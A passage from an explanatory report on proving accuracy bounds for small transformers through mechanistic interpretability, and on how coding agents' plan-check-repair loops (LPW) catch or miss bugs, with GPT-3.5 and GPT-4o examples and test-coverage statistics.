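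where f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest proof runs the model on all 64^4 inputs, about 16.8 million. Shorter proofs use the method to avoid most of this work, and they assume the worst about every part of the model that the method does not explain. The table gives averages over 151 trained models.

| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
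| Split the model into three paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the detected method | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models were right 99.92% of the time, and the researchers understood the models' method well. Yet the proof that relied most on that method could guarantee only about 70% accuracy. The weights contain many small, noise-like deviations from the method. These usually have little effect in practice, but a proof must allow for the worst combination of them unless it can rule that combination out. Gross and colleagues call these deviations structureless errors and expect them to accumulate as models get larger.

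With this approach, a wrong explanation of the method cannot produce a false guarantee. The bound holds for any weights, so a mistaken explanation only makes it weaker. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to judge explanations, because more accurate ones lead to tighter bounds. A readout that names a method doesn't provide a similar check of its own accuracy.

Later work has extended the approach to other small networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 59. The 512 neurons in its multi-layer perceptron together approximate an integral, as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. This let the researchers bound the perceptron's error without running it on every pair of numbers. They set a modest standard,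 counting a bound as meaningful if the relative error stayed below 100%. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to networks trained on other algebraic operations.

In all of these cases, people had to construct the proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle build a proof from a crosscoder instead, which is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates the related task of finding a part of a network that provably behaves like the whole over a continuous range of inputs. Its experiments use vision models.

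A comparable proof for a model that writes code would face two further obstacles. Running every input is impossible, because Gemma-2-2B has more than 10^540 possible prompts of 100 tokens. The function f would also have to be 1 exactly when the generated program is correct, and no algorithm can decide correctness for all programs. Even with such a proof, the result would be an average, so a model with a proven accuracy of 99% could still write a faulty program one time in a hundred, and the proof would not show which one.

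### Agents that run and repair their code

Programmers rarely rely on a first draft, and coding agents do not have to either. If an agent can run its program, see the failure and fix it, a wrong loop bound may take only a few seconds to correct. The gap between a correct method and a correct program may then matter less.

*Planning-Driven Programming* (Lei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. Its workflow, LPW, checks the plan and the program separately. The model first writes a plan in words and uses it to work through a few visible tests step by step, without running code. If the final result differs from the expected one, the model revises the plan. After this check, it writes the program and runs it on the same tests. If a test fails, the model compares the values the program printed with those it worked out from the plan to find where they differ.

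One exercise asks for the k largest numbers in a list, in ascending order. GPT-3.5 first planned to sort the list in descending order and return the first k elements. Working through the test for [-3,-4,5] and k = 3 showed that the order was wrong, so it added a step to reverse them. But its program left that step out:

```python
def maximum(arr, k):
    arr.sort(reverse=True)
    return arr[:k]
```

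A real model wrote this miscoded solution, and the error is almost the same as reading the sorted digits from the wrong end. The program returned [5,-3,-4], while the plan gave [-4,-3,5]. The model found the missing step and corrected the last line to `return arr[:k][::-1]`.

Lei and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's plans for all 164 HumanEval problems by hand and judged 152 (92.7%) correct. Of these, 96.1% led to a correct program, while none of the wrong plans did. Without the repair phase, the overall pass rate fell from 89.0% to 79.9%. If wrong plans never led to correct programs in that version either, about 86% of the correct plans did so before repair, and repair removed more than two thirds of the failures that followed a correct plan.

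The remaining failures show the limits of the tests. In one exercise, the program must count the sentences that begin with the word "I". Sentences can end with a full stop, a question mark or an exclamation mark. GPT-3.5's plan listed all three marks, but its program split the text only at full stops. With the same workflow, GPT-4o wrote a program that checked for the letter "I" instead of the word, so it also counted "Is the sky blue?". Both programs passed the visible tests, so the workflow did not try to repair them. When the researchers added "Is the sky blue?" to the visible tests, GPT-4o wrote a correct program.

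Programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones were more common on harder problems. With GPT-4o, they made up 12.9% of the programs for recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 19.3% of those for CodeContests, another collection of contest problems. Of the programs that passed the visible tests, about 82% were correct on LiveCodeBench and 64% on CodeContests.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models make fewer errors, but the same limit appears in more recent results. In *FrontierOR*, many of Claude Fable 5's programs ran on the small test case after debugging but failed on the large ones.

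Repair makes miscoding less common, but the assurance comes from the checks. Suppose two agents produce the same program text, it passes the same tests, and a researcher has read a correct method from only one agent's activations. The two programs behave identically on every input, so any fault the tests missed is in both, including the one written by the agent whose activations were read.

The assurance a repair loop gives therefore depends on its stopping condition. LPW stops revising a program once it passes a handful of examples, and on CodeContests more than a third of the programs that passed were wrong. The agents that Sosso and colleagues tested could also revise their work after a failure, but a program counted as certified only if Lean accepted a proof that it met its specification for every input. A certified program could still be wrong, mainly because the specification itself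 could be wrong.
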